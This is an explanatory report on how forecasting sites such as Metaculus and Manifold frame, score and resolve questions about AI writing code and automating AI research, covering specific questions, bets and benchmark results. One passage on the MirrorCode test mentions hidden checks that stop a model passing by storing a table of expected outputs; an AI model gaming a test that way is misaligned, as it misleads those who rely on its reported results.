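# Forecasting-platform questions on automated coding and automated AI research

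## How forecasting platforms turn a question about AI into a number

Forecasting platforms are websites where members of the public estimate the probability or date of a future event. The operator combines their estimates into one figure and later compares it with what happened. Since the end of 2016, people have used these sites to ask when AI will write computer programs and, more recently, when AI will do the job of the researchers who build it. The answers circulate as dates and percentages without the wording of the question, who will judge the outcome, or the date the figure was read, any of which can change what the figure means.

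Most of the figures below come from two sites. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus, which collects probabilities from its users and scores their accuracy. Manifold runs a prediction market where users bet play money.

### A Metaculus question from opening to resolution

Any logged-in user can propose a question to Metaculus. Moderators select and edit proposals, then publish them with a title, a background section and resolution criteria, which are the written rules that define what counts as the event and who or what decides. Only the criteria are binding, so they override the title and background if there is a conflict. Some phrases have a fixed meaning across the site. "Before 2030" means before midnight UTC on January 1, 2030. A "credible source" can be a news report, an academic article or a public statement by an authority with specific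 knowledge, provided that nobody seriously disputes its correctness. That condition could disqualify some sources on AI questions, since people often dispute what an AI system has achieved.

On a yes/no question, a registered Metaculus forecaster enters a probability between 0.1% and 99.9%. On a question about a date or a quantity, the forecaster draws a curve showing how likely each possible value is. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while after a question opens so that the earliest forecasts do not influence the later ones. Forecasters can revise their forecasts until the question closes. Staff then resolve it according to its criteria.

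Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if the evidence about the world is too thin or contradictory to determine the answer. If the evidence is clear but the question's wording doesn't cover what happened, Metaculus annuls the question, which closes it without an answer. For example, it may annul a question that describes how the answer could become Yes but gives no workable way for it to resolve No. Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, so older questions with flawed wording are also labeled Ambiguous. For questions that might rank in the top 1% by impact, Metaculus can appoint a resolution council, a named person or group that decides how the question resolves.

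### The community prediction

The main number on a Metaculus question page is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. Metaculus uses only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest (n = 1) to newest (n = N), and weights each in proportion to e^√n. On a yes/no question, the community prediction is the value at which the sum of the weights, added from the lowest forecast upwards, passes half the total.

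Suppose five people have forecast, from oldest to newest, 10%, 30%, 20%, 50% and 40%. Sorted by size, they look like this:

| Forecast | Position in time (n) | Weight e^√n | Share of weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 (oldest) | 2.72 | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 3 | 5.65 | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| 30% | 2 | 4.11 | 14.1% | 42.7% |
| 40% | 5 (newest) | 9.36 | 32.0% | 74.7% |
| 50% | 4 | 7.39 | 25.3% | 100% |

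An ordinary median would be 30%. The weighted one is 40%, because the running total crosses one half there.

The weighting favours recent forecasts much more strongly in a large crowd. Metaculus chose the formula so that roughly √N new forecasts can shift the figure substantially on a question with N forecasters. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten hold about 43% of the weight; with 1,000, the newest 32 hold about 41%. The figure for a question with a thousand forecasters therefore mostly reflects the few dozen who forecast last. This keeps it current, but a burst of forecasts after a product launch can move it considerably even if most earlier forecasters have not changed their minds.

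By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it. On a twenty-year question, a forecast can therefore stand for two years without either.

### Points instead of stakes

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, though some tournaments pay prizes. They earn a score, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why honest forecasting is the best way to raise it. On a yes/no question, the Baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% therefore scores zero either way. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and enters 80% gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, so they should expect an average of +28. If they entered 90% instead, they would get +85 or −232, and should expect an average of only +21. The Peer score compares each forecaster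 with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time the question is open, so an early correct forecast earns more than a late one.

Forecasters can also score well with less effort by copying the community prediction. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reported that one of its authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought a newcomer who did nothing else could reach the top 100 within a few months. Copied forecasts add no information, and the paper argued that copiers also seldom return to update them, which makes the community prediction slow to reflect news. Metaculus has since retired the points system that the paper criticised, which was its main score until late 2023. Copying is still tempting because the community prediction outperforms most of the individuals who contribute to it. Hiding the community prediction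 at the start of a question and withdrawing stale forecasts both help, but probably neither solves the problem.

The crowd's record is good on questions that have resolved. For those that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the community prediction. That score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. But the calculation includes only questions that could be resolved by 2021, so it is weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for the 2030s.

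### Manifold: a price and a creator

On Manifold, users trade shares with a play currency called mana (M) that they can't convert into cash. A YES share pays M1 if the answer turns out to be yes and nothing otherwise. If the price is M0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, each share has an expected profit of M0.10, so the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Once the price reaches M0.60, the trader has no reason to buy more. This is why Manifold displays the price as a probability.

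The price is a less reliable estimate of probability when few people trade or when the question resolves far in the future. An automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price, takes the other side of trades from a limited pool of mana, and when that pool is small, one confident trader can move the price a long way. Traders also have less incentive to correct prices on distant events. If a market on an event before 2040 stands at 20% and a trader believes the probability is 10%, a NO share costs M0.80 and is worth M0.90 to that trader, but the 12.5% gain may take more than a decade to arrive. Manifold reduces this problem by lending traders mana against their holdings, but wrong prices on distant events can still persist.

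Anyone can create a market on Manifold, and the creator normally settles it by reading the criteria and using their own judgement, so the price is a forecast of what that person will decide. The creator can also resolve the market to a percentage between yes and no. Under Manifold's rules, moderators can correct a resolution that everyone can see is wrong, but must leave alone one that is defensible, "even if poorly". If the criteria are unclear and the creator has gone silent, three moderators must agree on a reading. Otherwise the market resolves to N/A, which annuls it and returns traders' mana. A creator who profits from their own ambiguous resolution gets the benefit of the doubt the first time, unless the fraud is obvious.

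According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, a staff member at the real-money exchange Kalshi decides whether events satisfy the criteria. At Polymarket, another real-money exchange, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on the outcome, and voters on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners.

### Four ways to put the question

A question about when AI will be able to do a task can take four forms, each of which produces a different kind of number.

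The simplest format is a yes/no question with a deadline, which yields one probability. As of its last update, on June 26, 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a page that collects figures from Metaculus and Manifold, gave an 18% chance that AI would surpass humans in coding ability by December 2026. The page listed no trader count beside the figure, and the short label doesn't define "surpass".

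On an open-date question, which has no single deadline, forecasters spread their probability over a range of dates, usually leaving some for "later than the last date shown". The result is a median date.

A date ladder is a set of linked yes/no questions about whether the same event will happen before successive dates. The AI Digest page has one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most mental work. On the same day in June 2026, it stood at 32% before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. The median is the date at which the probability crosses 50%, and a straight line between the first two figures puts it in the summer of 2029. The forecasts in a ladder can also be inconsistent. This one gave 80% before 2039 but 78% before 2040, although anything that happens before 2039 also happens before 2040. Small errors like this are fairly common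 when people forecast each date separately, which is a reason not to read much into a difference of two points.

In the last form of question, forecasters estimate a quantity on a fixed date, such as the change in US employment by 2035 in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. They estimate the size of an effect, so their forecasts don't directly show when AI will be able to do a job.

### Reading a median and a middle half

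For dates and quantities, Metaculus shows the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of the crowd's combined forecast. The crowd sees a 50% chance that the event will happen by the median date, which is not necessarily the most likely date. It also sees a 50% chance that the answer will fall between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

A hypothetical forecast might have a median of 2031 and a middle half from 2028 to 2040. The crowd then gives a one in four chance to a date before 2028 and a one in four chance to a date after 2040 or never. The middle half extends nine years after the median but only three years before it, which is normal for events that unforeseen trouble could delay. Two crowds with the same median of 2031 can still disagree widely if the middle half spans three years for one and twenty for the other.

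The AGI ladder can be read the same way. It passed 25% before 2028 and reached 75% only at the start of 2037. A headline of "2029" would fairly summarize the midpoint but would poorly represent what the forecasters believed, because it would leave out that wide range.

### Why a median date moves when nothing happens

Medians for AI events often slide later, and people tend to take the slide as pessimism. Some of it is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance p of happening in every year, given that it has not happened yet. The chance that it has still not happened after t years is (1 − p)^t. The median is the time m at which this equals one half:

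m = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p)

With p = 10%, m is 6.58 years, so on January 1, 2024 this forecaster's median date is the end of July 2030. If a year then passes without the event and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median is still 6.58 years away, at the end of July 2031. The median date moves one day later each day, and so do both ends of the middle half.

On a yes/no question, the same thing appears as a falling percentage. At the start of 2024, this forecaster gives the event a 47% chance of happening before 2030, and at the start of 2025, a 41% chance.

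A median date that stays the same can therefore be a sign of growing confidence. To keep a median of July 2030 throughout 2024, the forecaster above would have to raise the yearly chance from 10% to about 11.7%. But a forecaster need not assume a constant yearly chance. Someone who is sure that an event will happen between 2030 and 2034 has no reason to move the median if 2025 passes without the event, because they never expected it that year. A median can also stay the same because users haven't updated their forecasts. A curve that a user drew in 2024 and never changed still puts some of its probability on months that have already passed. It is therefore useful to compare how far the median has moved with how much time has passed, and to check how many people have updated recently.

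### A proxy or a judge

Forecasting platforms depend on someone being able to tell whether an event occurred, so every question writer has to choose how that will be judged. One option is a precise proxy, such as a score on a named test or a figure in a government table. Almost anyone can check it, and forecasters know in advance what will count. But the proxy may not match what people care about. *Mantic Monday* describes a case from the war in Ukraine, in which Polymarket traders bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad. The criteria named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the deadline, someone there altered the map to show a capture that had not taken place. Polymarket settled on yes, and the institute later called the change unapproved.

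The other option is to describe the event faithfully and leave the decision to a judge. This can go wrong even without misconduct. Astral Codex Ten also describes a market where traders bet over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that only some people called a suit, and the voters switched sides several times before settling on no.

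Metaculus leans towards the proxy, asking in its guidelines for "tangible, objective facts" that are not a matter of opinion, while Manifold leaves room for the judge's opinion. Neither policy removes the difficulty for automated coding, where people want to know something like whether "AI can do what a good programmer does". If a question writer replaces that with a test score, a system may pass the test and still be of little use on a real project, but keeping the original wording forces forecasters to guess what the judge will think a good programmer does.

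## The first questions about programs that write programs, from 2016

On December 31, 2016, Metaculus opened *When will programs write programs for us?* (question 405), one of its first questions on automated coding. 170 people predicted a date before forecasting closed on January 1, 2020, and their final median was November 16, 2026. Metaculus later resolved the question to July 7, 2021, which was earlier than the forecast's 25th percentile.

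| | Date | Years after forecasting closed | Distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | July 7, 2021 | 1.5 | – |
| 25th percentile | March 27, 2023 | 3.2 | 1 year 8 months |
| Median | November 16, 2026 | 6.9 | 5 years 4 months |
| 75th percentile | July 2032 | 12.5 | 11 years |

The crowd therefore gave the event less than a one in four chance of happening as early as it did. One such miss is weak evidence against the forecasters, because even perfectly calibrated forecasters should expect one in four events to happen before their lower quartile. The size of the gap is more worrying, because the median when forecasting closed implied a wait of almost seven years and the event took eighteen months.

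The miss may be a little worse than the table shows, because curves that nobody had updated since 2017 still included some probability for years that had already passed. Moving that probability to later years would make all three percentiles later.

Metaculus also scored the combined forecast over the life of the question. Forecasters drew their curves on an axis that ran from February 2017 to January 2050 but gave more room to near dates, so its midpoint was June 2023. Someone with no opinion, who spread probability evenly along the axis, would have had a median of about that date, more than three years closer to the outcome than the crowd's median. The Baseline score gives that flat curve roughly zero and rewards probability placed near the true date. The crowd scored 9.3, slightly better than the flat curve. Its Peer score was 31.4, which means it did better than its average member.

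### Codex and the date of the answer

Metaculus gives its answer only as a date, July 7, 2021. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) has the same date and introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex is the obvious candidate for the system behind Metaculus's answer, but the matching date is the only evidence.

Codex turned short descriptions into short programs. OpenAI built a test called HumanEval to measure how well it did this. Each problem gives the model a docstring, a plain-English description of what a Python function should do, and the model has to write a working function. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-3, the general language model OpenAI had released the year before, solved none, and an open model called GPT-J solved 11.4%.

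With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% of the problems, up from 28.8% with one attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, 100 independent attempts at that initial success rate would have solved nearly all of them. Instead, Codex failed every attempt on about three in ten problems. According to the paper, Codex struggled with docstrings that described long chains of operations and with keeping track of which operation applied to which variable.

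So if Codex did settle question 405, the bar was low. The title suggests a higher bar, with people handing their programming over to programs, and a forecaster who read it that way would reasonably have chosen a later date than one who was thinking of ten-line functions. The five-year miss could come from underestimating AI, misjudging what Metaculus would accept, or both.

Professional researchers made a similar error with a more detailed definition. In a 2016 survey, AI experts put the median date for writing simple Python programs at 2026, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that AI had reached this milestone in 2021. The article called such grading "hard and subjective", and the Python item is an example. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* reports that its reviewers at first disagreed about whether AI had met the milestone as worded. The survey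 had restricted what the system could be given, starting with a specification of what counts as a sorted list. Codex had learned from a huge collection of human code, which surely included plenty of sorting programs. Whether it met the milestone depends on whether that training counts as something the system "is given", which the survey's writers had little reason to think about in 2016.

On another reading of the question, the crowd was nearly right. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that the vast majority of people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now coded entirely through AI systems. Many had also started to use AI to write the tests and check the code. Given Clark's position, the people he meets are not typical programmers. Still, the practice he described is much closer to what "programs write programs for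 us" sounds like, and it had happened within months of the crowd's median date.

### Question 406 and its chain of three systems

In the scenario for Question 406, "When will AIs program programs that can program AIs?", someone asks an AI to make a general-purpose programming system. That system must itself be able to "write from scratch a deep-learning system capable of transcribing human speech". The question resolves to the date on which an AI exists that could comply with the request "if it chose to".

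Because of the word "could", the condition can be met without anyone making the request, paying for the computers or publishing a result. Whoever resolves the question must therefore decide whether an existing AI would succeed at a task it may never have been given. The sentence also sets no maximum error rate for the transcriber, so an inaccurate one might qualify.

Some commenters on the question have argued that existing models already qualify. Large public collections of recorded speech with transcripts are free to download, and a standard training script for a standard neural network takes fewer than a hundred lines. Any modern coding model can write such a script, and running it on those recordings would produce the transcriber at the end of the chain.

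The programmer is itself a coding model, so training it takes far more computing power. But the method is much the same, using standard datasets and a standard procedure. A builder that can write out these steps could therefore meet the criteria if someone supplied the hardware. The criteria do not specify whether anyone would.

The reply depends on what "from scratch" means. On the reading above, it means that the programmer writes the code instead of adapting a finished program. But it could also mean that the programmer has to devise the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that makes up a neural network. In that case, a system that downloads public data and trains a textbook network would not qualify, because it did not design the network.

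The question's background section supports this stricter reading. According to that section, an AI that can design a system that designs other systems could presumably also design "upgrades or superior alternatives to itself". The result would be recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor. A program that transcribes a textbook would be no evidence of that, so the author presumably wanted something harder.

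Under Metaculus's rules, though, only the criteria are binding, and the operative sentence doesn't require the design to be new. The text therefore better supports the view that the criteria have already been met, while the question's apparent purpose better supports waiting. A public demonstration of the whole chain would considerably weaken the case for waiting, but nobody seems to have run one.

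### Why building to order is not self-improvement

The background's argument has a gap on any reading. Let q₀ be the quality of the builder, q₁ the quality of the system it makes, q₂ the quality of the system that one makes, and so on. Recursive self-improvement requires q₁ > q₀, q₂ > q₁, and so on for many steps. But a builder that works to a specification gets the design from the specification. If it is given a published design, q₁ is about as high as that design allows, even if the builder is much better. If the new system then follows the same specification, q₂ equals q₁ and the process stalls at its first step.

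To get any further, the builder would have to find a design that nobody gave it and recognize that the design is better. A coding model can easily make up a random architecture and write code for it that runs without errors, but most such architectures perform badly. Choosing among them is hard, and a test of whether a system can build a working speech transcriber barely measures that skill.

Even a program that builds better successors may not keep improving them for long. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a disagreement about this that is older than question 406. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in ability. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet answered that fundamental constraints or diminishing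 returns would prevent one. For example, if each generation gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first gain.

Work in 2026 has made the difference between building and inventing more concrete. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found AI strong on very large software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking. The author expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete about half of such tasks even when they would take a person years. Yet the same author put the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, up from around 15%. Training a conventional speech transcriber is clearly one of the easily checked tasks. So an AI that satisfies the lenient reading of question 406 already exists or is very close, while one that satisfies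 the strict reading could be years away.

### What the median for question 406 is a median of

In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a page of questions about AI, listed a median date of April 24, 2028 for question 406, with 627 forecasters. Later that year, with the question still open, Metaculus showed a median of April 4, 2028, with 626 forecasters and the middle half of the forecast running from March 22, 2026 to February 2033. The twenty-day shift is negligible compared with that range.

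The lower quartile is odd because in late 2025 the crowd gave a one in four chance that the answer would be a date before the end of March 2026. Some of that probability may have come from old curves that nobody had revised. Some probably came from people who thought that the builder already existed and expected Metaculus to agree, perhaps with a date in the past. The crowd also gave a one in four chance to dates after February 2033, which is hard to explain if forecasters read the question leniently. A crowd split over the meaning of "from scratch" could easily produce a curve like this, and its median might fall in years that neither group thought especially likely.

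Forecasters do not appear to expect the rapid self-improvement described in the background either. In June 2026, Metaculus showed a median of February 2033 for its general AI question, almost five years later than the median recorded in 2025 for question 406. If forecasters expected the builder to start improving itself quickly, they should have put the two dates closer together. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different months and different groups of people, but it is consistent with many forecasters predicting the weaker event.

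### Question 495: coding from described rules

A third early question, *Reliable automatic coding of described rules by 2030?*, came from a user called Anthony. It had a yes/no answer and drew forecasts from 108 people. In October 2024 the community prediction was 63% and the ordinary mean was 62.2%.

The tags on the question include the programming languages Java and Python, the AI company DeepMind, and two card games, *Hearthstone* and *Magic: The Gathering*, so the "described rules" were probably the text on the games' cards. Each card has a sentence or two that changes how the game works, and a programmer has to turn that text into code before anyone can play the card on a computer.

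This is a good test because a system would have to understand the rules of *Magic* as well as write valid Java to code the cards correctly. The code has to do one definite thing in every situation, so whoever writes it must decide what a card's text means when combined with the text of other cards. That can be hard enough that tournaments need human judges, who rely on precedent and a shared sense of fairness.

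The requirement that the system be "reliable" is also demanding. If a system codes each card correctly 99% of the time, its chance of getting a whole set of 250 cards right is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99.9% per card, the chance rises to 78%. Codex's first-attempt success rate of 28.8% was far below both levels, so someone could consistently think that AI had met the conditions of question 405 in 2021 but would take a long time to meet those of question 495.

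The 63% is also older than its October 2024 date, because the question had already closed to forecasts and was waiting for Metaculus to resolve it. Nobody could update the figure in response to newer models. On the same page, Metaculus listed a question at 90% about whether AI would reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines before 2030. That sounds like the harder task, and its figure was most likely higher because people could still update it.

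### The AI Index tournament of 2018–2019

Questions like these take so long to resolve that they are little help in judging how well the crowd forecasts AI. Metaculus got a quicker indication from a tournament it ran between December 2018 and December 2019 with the AI Index, a Stanford University project that tracks progress in the field. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarizes a talk about the tournament by Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus. The organizers interviewed people to find out which questions would be useful to policy makers, wrote 100 questions, and collected 2,700 predictions. Many questions were still open at the time of the summary. The community's average Brier score on the resolved ones was 0.146.

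Under this average of squared errors, a forecast of 63% on question 495 will score (0.63 − 1)² = 0.137 if the question resolves yes and 0.63² = 0.397 if it resolves no. Squaring penalizes large errors heavily, so a forecaster who says 95% and is wrong scores 0.903, more than twice the score of a wrong forecast of 63%.

The tournament crowd's score of 0.146 matches the expected score of a calibrated forecaster who is about 82% sure of every answer. A calibrated forecaster is someone whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time. If this person has the same confidence p in every answer, their expected score is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p) and equals 0.146 when p is about 82%.

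For comparison, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a Brier score of 0.127 for the community prediction across all of the site's questions, using forecasts from every point in a question's life. The record on AI questions looked weaker, and a critic called it "near chance". In an analysis of its AI forecasts, Metaculus replied, in effect, that a score of 0.207 is not near chance.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Calibrated forecaster's equivalent confidence |
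|---|---|---|
| All Metaculus questions, community prediction | 0.127 | 85% |
| AI Index tournament, questions resolved by the time of the summary | 0.146 | 82% |
| Score at issue in the "near chance" dispute | 0.207 | 71% |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 | 50% |

On this scale, Metaculus forecasts are right about seven times in ten, which is well short of the site's usual standard but still useful to know.

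However, Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare, because easy questions produce good scores. The Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, faced a harder set. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%. They also used the original form of the Brier score, which adds the squared error on "no" to the squared error on "yes". That doubles every score, so the tournament crowd's 0.146 would become 0.292 and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.5.

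The crowds on the AI questions were small, too. The AI Index tournament averaged 27 predictions per question, and some of those were probably repeat forecasts by the same people. Metaculus hosted the tournament on a separate part of the site for AI, and *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found that questions there attracted less interest than AI questions on the main site. A quarter of the way through its life, the median question on the AI site had 12 predictions, compared with 39 for the median AI question on the main site. With so few predictions, two or three confident people can move the community prediction a long way.

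The crowd on question 405 expected AI to arrive later than it did, but forecasters also erred in the other direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* examined a later contest to forecast measures of AI progress and found that overly optimistic forecasts tended to be far too optimistic. In those cases, the true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th percentile and the median.

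## Large programs and entry-level AI programmers, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, Codex could already complete short functions, and GitHub sold a programming assistant built on it. So question writers on forecasting platforms asked about larger tasks. Some asked about AI writing programs of many thousands of lines, and others about AI doing everything a newly hired programmer does.

### Marcus's 10,000-line test

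In May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against him and listed five things he predicted AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or conversation with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries would not count. The other four were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five.

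Marcus had adapted the list from something he and Ernest Davis had written for someone working with Metaculus. Matthew Barnett then posted all five tests on Metaculus as questions with a 2030 deadline. In June 2022, Astral Codex Ten concluded from the forecasts that Musk would probably win, though Musk had not accepted the bet.

Forecasters later became more confident about the coding test. In October 2024, its forecast was 88% in the list of related questions beside Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*. The cook question was then at 27%, with 296 forecasters. By late 2025, the coding forecast had risen to 95%, with 237 forecasters. These listings give the coding question's title and forecast but not its resolution criteria, so Marcus's sentence is the best guide to what would count.

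### What "bug-free" could mean

Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected to that sentence almost immediately. One pointed out that people can't consistently write 10,000 lines of code without a bug either, and certainly not without testing. Another suspected that a precise enough definition of "bug-free" would itself take 10,000 lines.

Arithmetic supports the first objection. If each line of a 10,000-line program independently has a chance q of containing a bug, the chance that the whole program has none is (1 − q)^10,000. For that chance to reach 50%, q can be at most about 1 in 14,400, and for 90%, which is closer to "reliably", at most about 1 in 95,000. Testing could not confirm such a rate, because a program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried.

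A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications, which state in a precise logical language what a program must do. The models had to write each program and prove that it met its specification. They succeeded on 82% of the problems in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The tasks were far smaller than 10,000 lines.

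But Marcus's test starts from ordinary English, and a proof can't show that the formal specification captures what the user meant. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) gives the example of a request to "add error handling to this function", which could mean catching exceptions, checking the inputs, returning error codes or keeping a log. A program that does one of these is correct on one reading and buggy on another. A human contractor would ask which the client wanted, and one Astral Codex Ten reader thought an AI's handling of such questions might be a better test of its intelligence than the code.

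Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* avoids most of this by requiring only that the AI's program have no more bugs than a human's. Its creator called "bug-free" silly and untestable, and decides by impression how many small bugs equal one serious bug. The AI may use libraries as much as human programmers do, ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit more than once. It has to manage the small and medium projects that a typical programmer at a big technology company could do, but not, say, an efficient optimizing compiler.

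This version is clearly easier to satisfy, yet traders gave it a lower probability. It stood at 80% with 112 traders in July 2025 and at 82% on Manifold in December 2025, compared with 95% for the stricter wording on Metaculus. The long wait for resolution may explain part of the gap, because a trader who agreed with Metaculus would expect to get back M0.95 for every M0.82 spent, a gain of 16% over four years, or less than 4% a year. Metaculus forecasters were probably also assuming that whoever resolved the question would read "bug-free" generously, since 95% would be hard to defend under a literal reading.

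### A second bet on the same sentence

Marcus reused the sentence in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The bet keeps the term "bug-free" and leaves the decision to a panel of judges with broad discretion. The judges may count an untried task as feasible if it could be done with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Question 406 also raised the problem of judging an untried task, but it set no such limit.

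Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses and Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage needed to be about 91% confident of winning for the odds to be fair to him. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. They could still have been optimistic about the coding task, because three of the ten tasks are Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, and AI must do at least one of those for Brundage to reach the eight he needs. At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task but could not do as many as four of the ten.

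The coding task looked much closer in 2026. The research group Epoch AI built a test called MirrorCode, in which an AI has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code or using the internet. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recreated gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit whose original has about 16,000 lines. The test included hidden checks, so the model couldn't pass by storing a table of expected outputs. A result like this is strong evidence for a yes on Manifold's version, but weaker evidence on Marcus's wording, because an existing program defines the required behavior much more exactly than an English description does, and because passing hidden tests doesn't rule out bugs.

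### The 50,000-line question

On June 13, 2023, Metaculus user LordNPython opened a question asking when a free, public AI would write working programs of at least 50,000 lines. The programs had to be five times as long as Marcus's, but they only had to work. The median forecast from 38 people was July 28, 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on June 25, 2024, although forecasting was due to continue until 2050. The archived page gives the question's title, but not its criteria or the reason for the annulment.

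Even the title has weak points that could explain the annulment. A program that only prints 50,000 fixed sentences, one per line, has 50,000 lines and works. Many companies offer limited free use each day, so a user might get the whole program for nothing over several weeks, but it is unclear whether that makes the AI "free". If the user also has to join the pieces and ask for repairs, someone must decide whether the AI wrote the program.

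Other questions based on length had similar problems. Good programmers often improve a program by shortening it, so a trader on Manifold's *Will an AI system be able to fully refactor a 10k+ line codebase before 2026?* asked whether a codebase would count if it started above 10,000 lines and ended well below. Another trader found the criteria too loose to justify investing much. On Manifold's *On Dec 31, 2025, will a widely available AI model be able to write a sophisticated 2000 line program?*, one discussion was about whether the AI had to succeed reliably or could make several attempts and keep the best. A participant there sensibly invited anyone who thought AI could already write such a program to demonstrate it by submitting a prompt that worked.

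A program's length is also a poor measure of its difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that large software projects nearly always split into smaller ones. One person might need a month for a project that a team could finish sooner by building, say, a checkout flow and an inventory panel in parallel. If most big programs are like this, an AI that can write good 1,000-line parts can do much of the work of writing a 10,000-line program. The remaining work is choosing the parts and making them fit together, which a line count doesn't measure.

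### The entry-level coder market

In 2022, the Manifold user vluzko created *Will there be entry-level AI coders by 2026?*, which defined the job by its tasks rather than by a number of lines of code. The AI receives work in the form an employee would, such as emails, a written specification or entries on an issue tracker. It makes a separate copy of the code (a branch or fork), edits it, writes tests and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the main program. It also goes back and forth with managers about testing and requirements. vluzko called this the full "just out of undergrad" coding loop. The criteria allowed companies to build extra tools to help the AI, and several models could share the work.

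The definition listed the steps but not how well the AI had to perform them. By April 2024, a trader had pointed out that someone could probably hack together a system that went through the loop badly. vluzko answered only in the comments, saying that the AI had to be as good as an entry-level coder and that the most straightforward route to a yes would be technology companies using AI for entry-level work.

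In March 2025, a trader called IsaacKing raised the point again, and vluzko answered that existing AIs could not already replace entry-level coders. Manifold then added an AI-written summary of this answer to the market's description. According to the summary, "current generation models available at the time of resolution" could not count as fully replacing entry-level coders. vluzko had been referring only to the AI of March 2025, but the summary, read literally, made a yes impossible, because any AI that qualified would have to be available when vluzko resolved the market. Traders apparently ignored the literal reading, since the price was higher a month later than in January.

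| Manifold page as of | Chance of yes | Traders | Mana traded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17, 2025 | 50% | 108 | 8,199 |
| April 4, 2025 | 60% | 127 | 15,000 |
| April 7, 2025 | 72% | 128 | 16,000 |
| December 6, 2025 | 36% | 142 | 24,000 |
| December 14, 2025 | 25% | 145 | 25,000 |
| January 6, 2026 | resolved no | 146 | 26,000 |

A copy of the Manifold page stored on July 12, 2025 shows 67%, but the number of traders is the same as on April 7, so the price may date from April.

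Small amounts of mana moved this market. The rise from 60% to 72% in three days came with one additional trader and roughly M1,000 of trading. Between April and early December, one trader bought M2,500 of NO, nearly a third of trading in that period, and commented that going back and forth with managers was "a deceptively high bar". The price fell 11 points in the second week of December, when IsaacKing reported spending over $200 trying to get Claude to complete a project he thought anyone he'd want to hire could do easily.

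vluzko resolved the market to no on January 6, 2026. It felt "incredibly close", vluzko wrote, but handing a junior developer's workload to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then just reviewing the result was still not useful. "Maybe next year."

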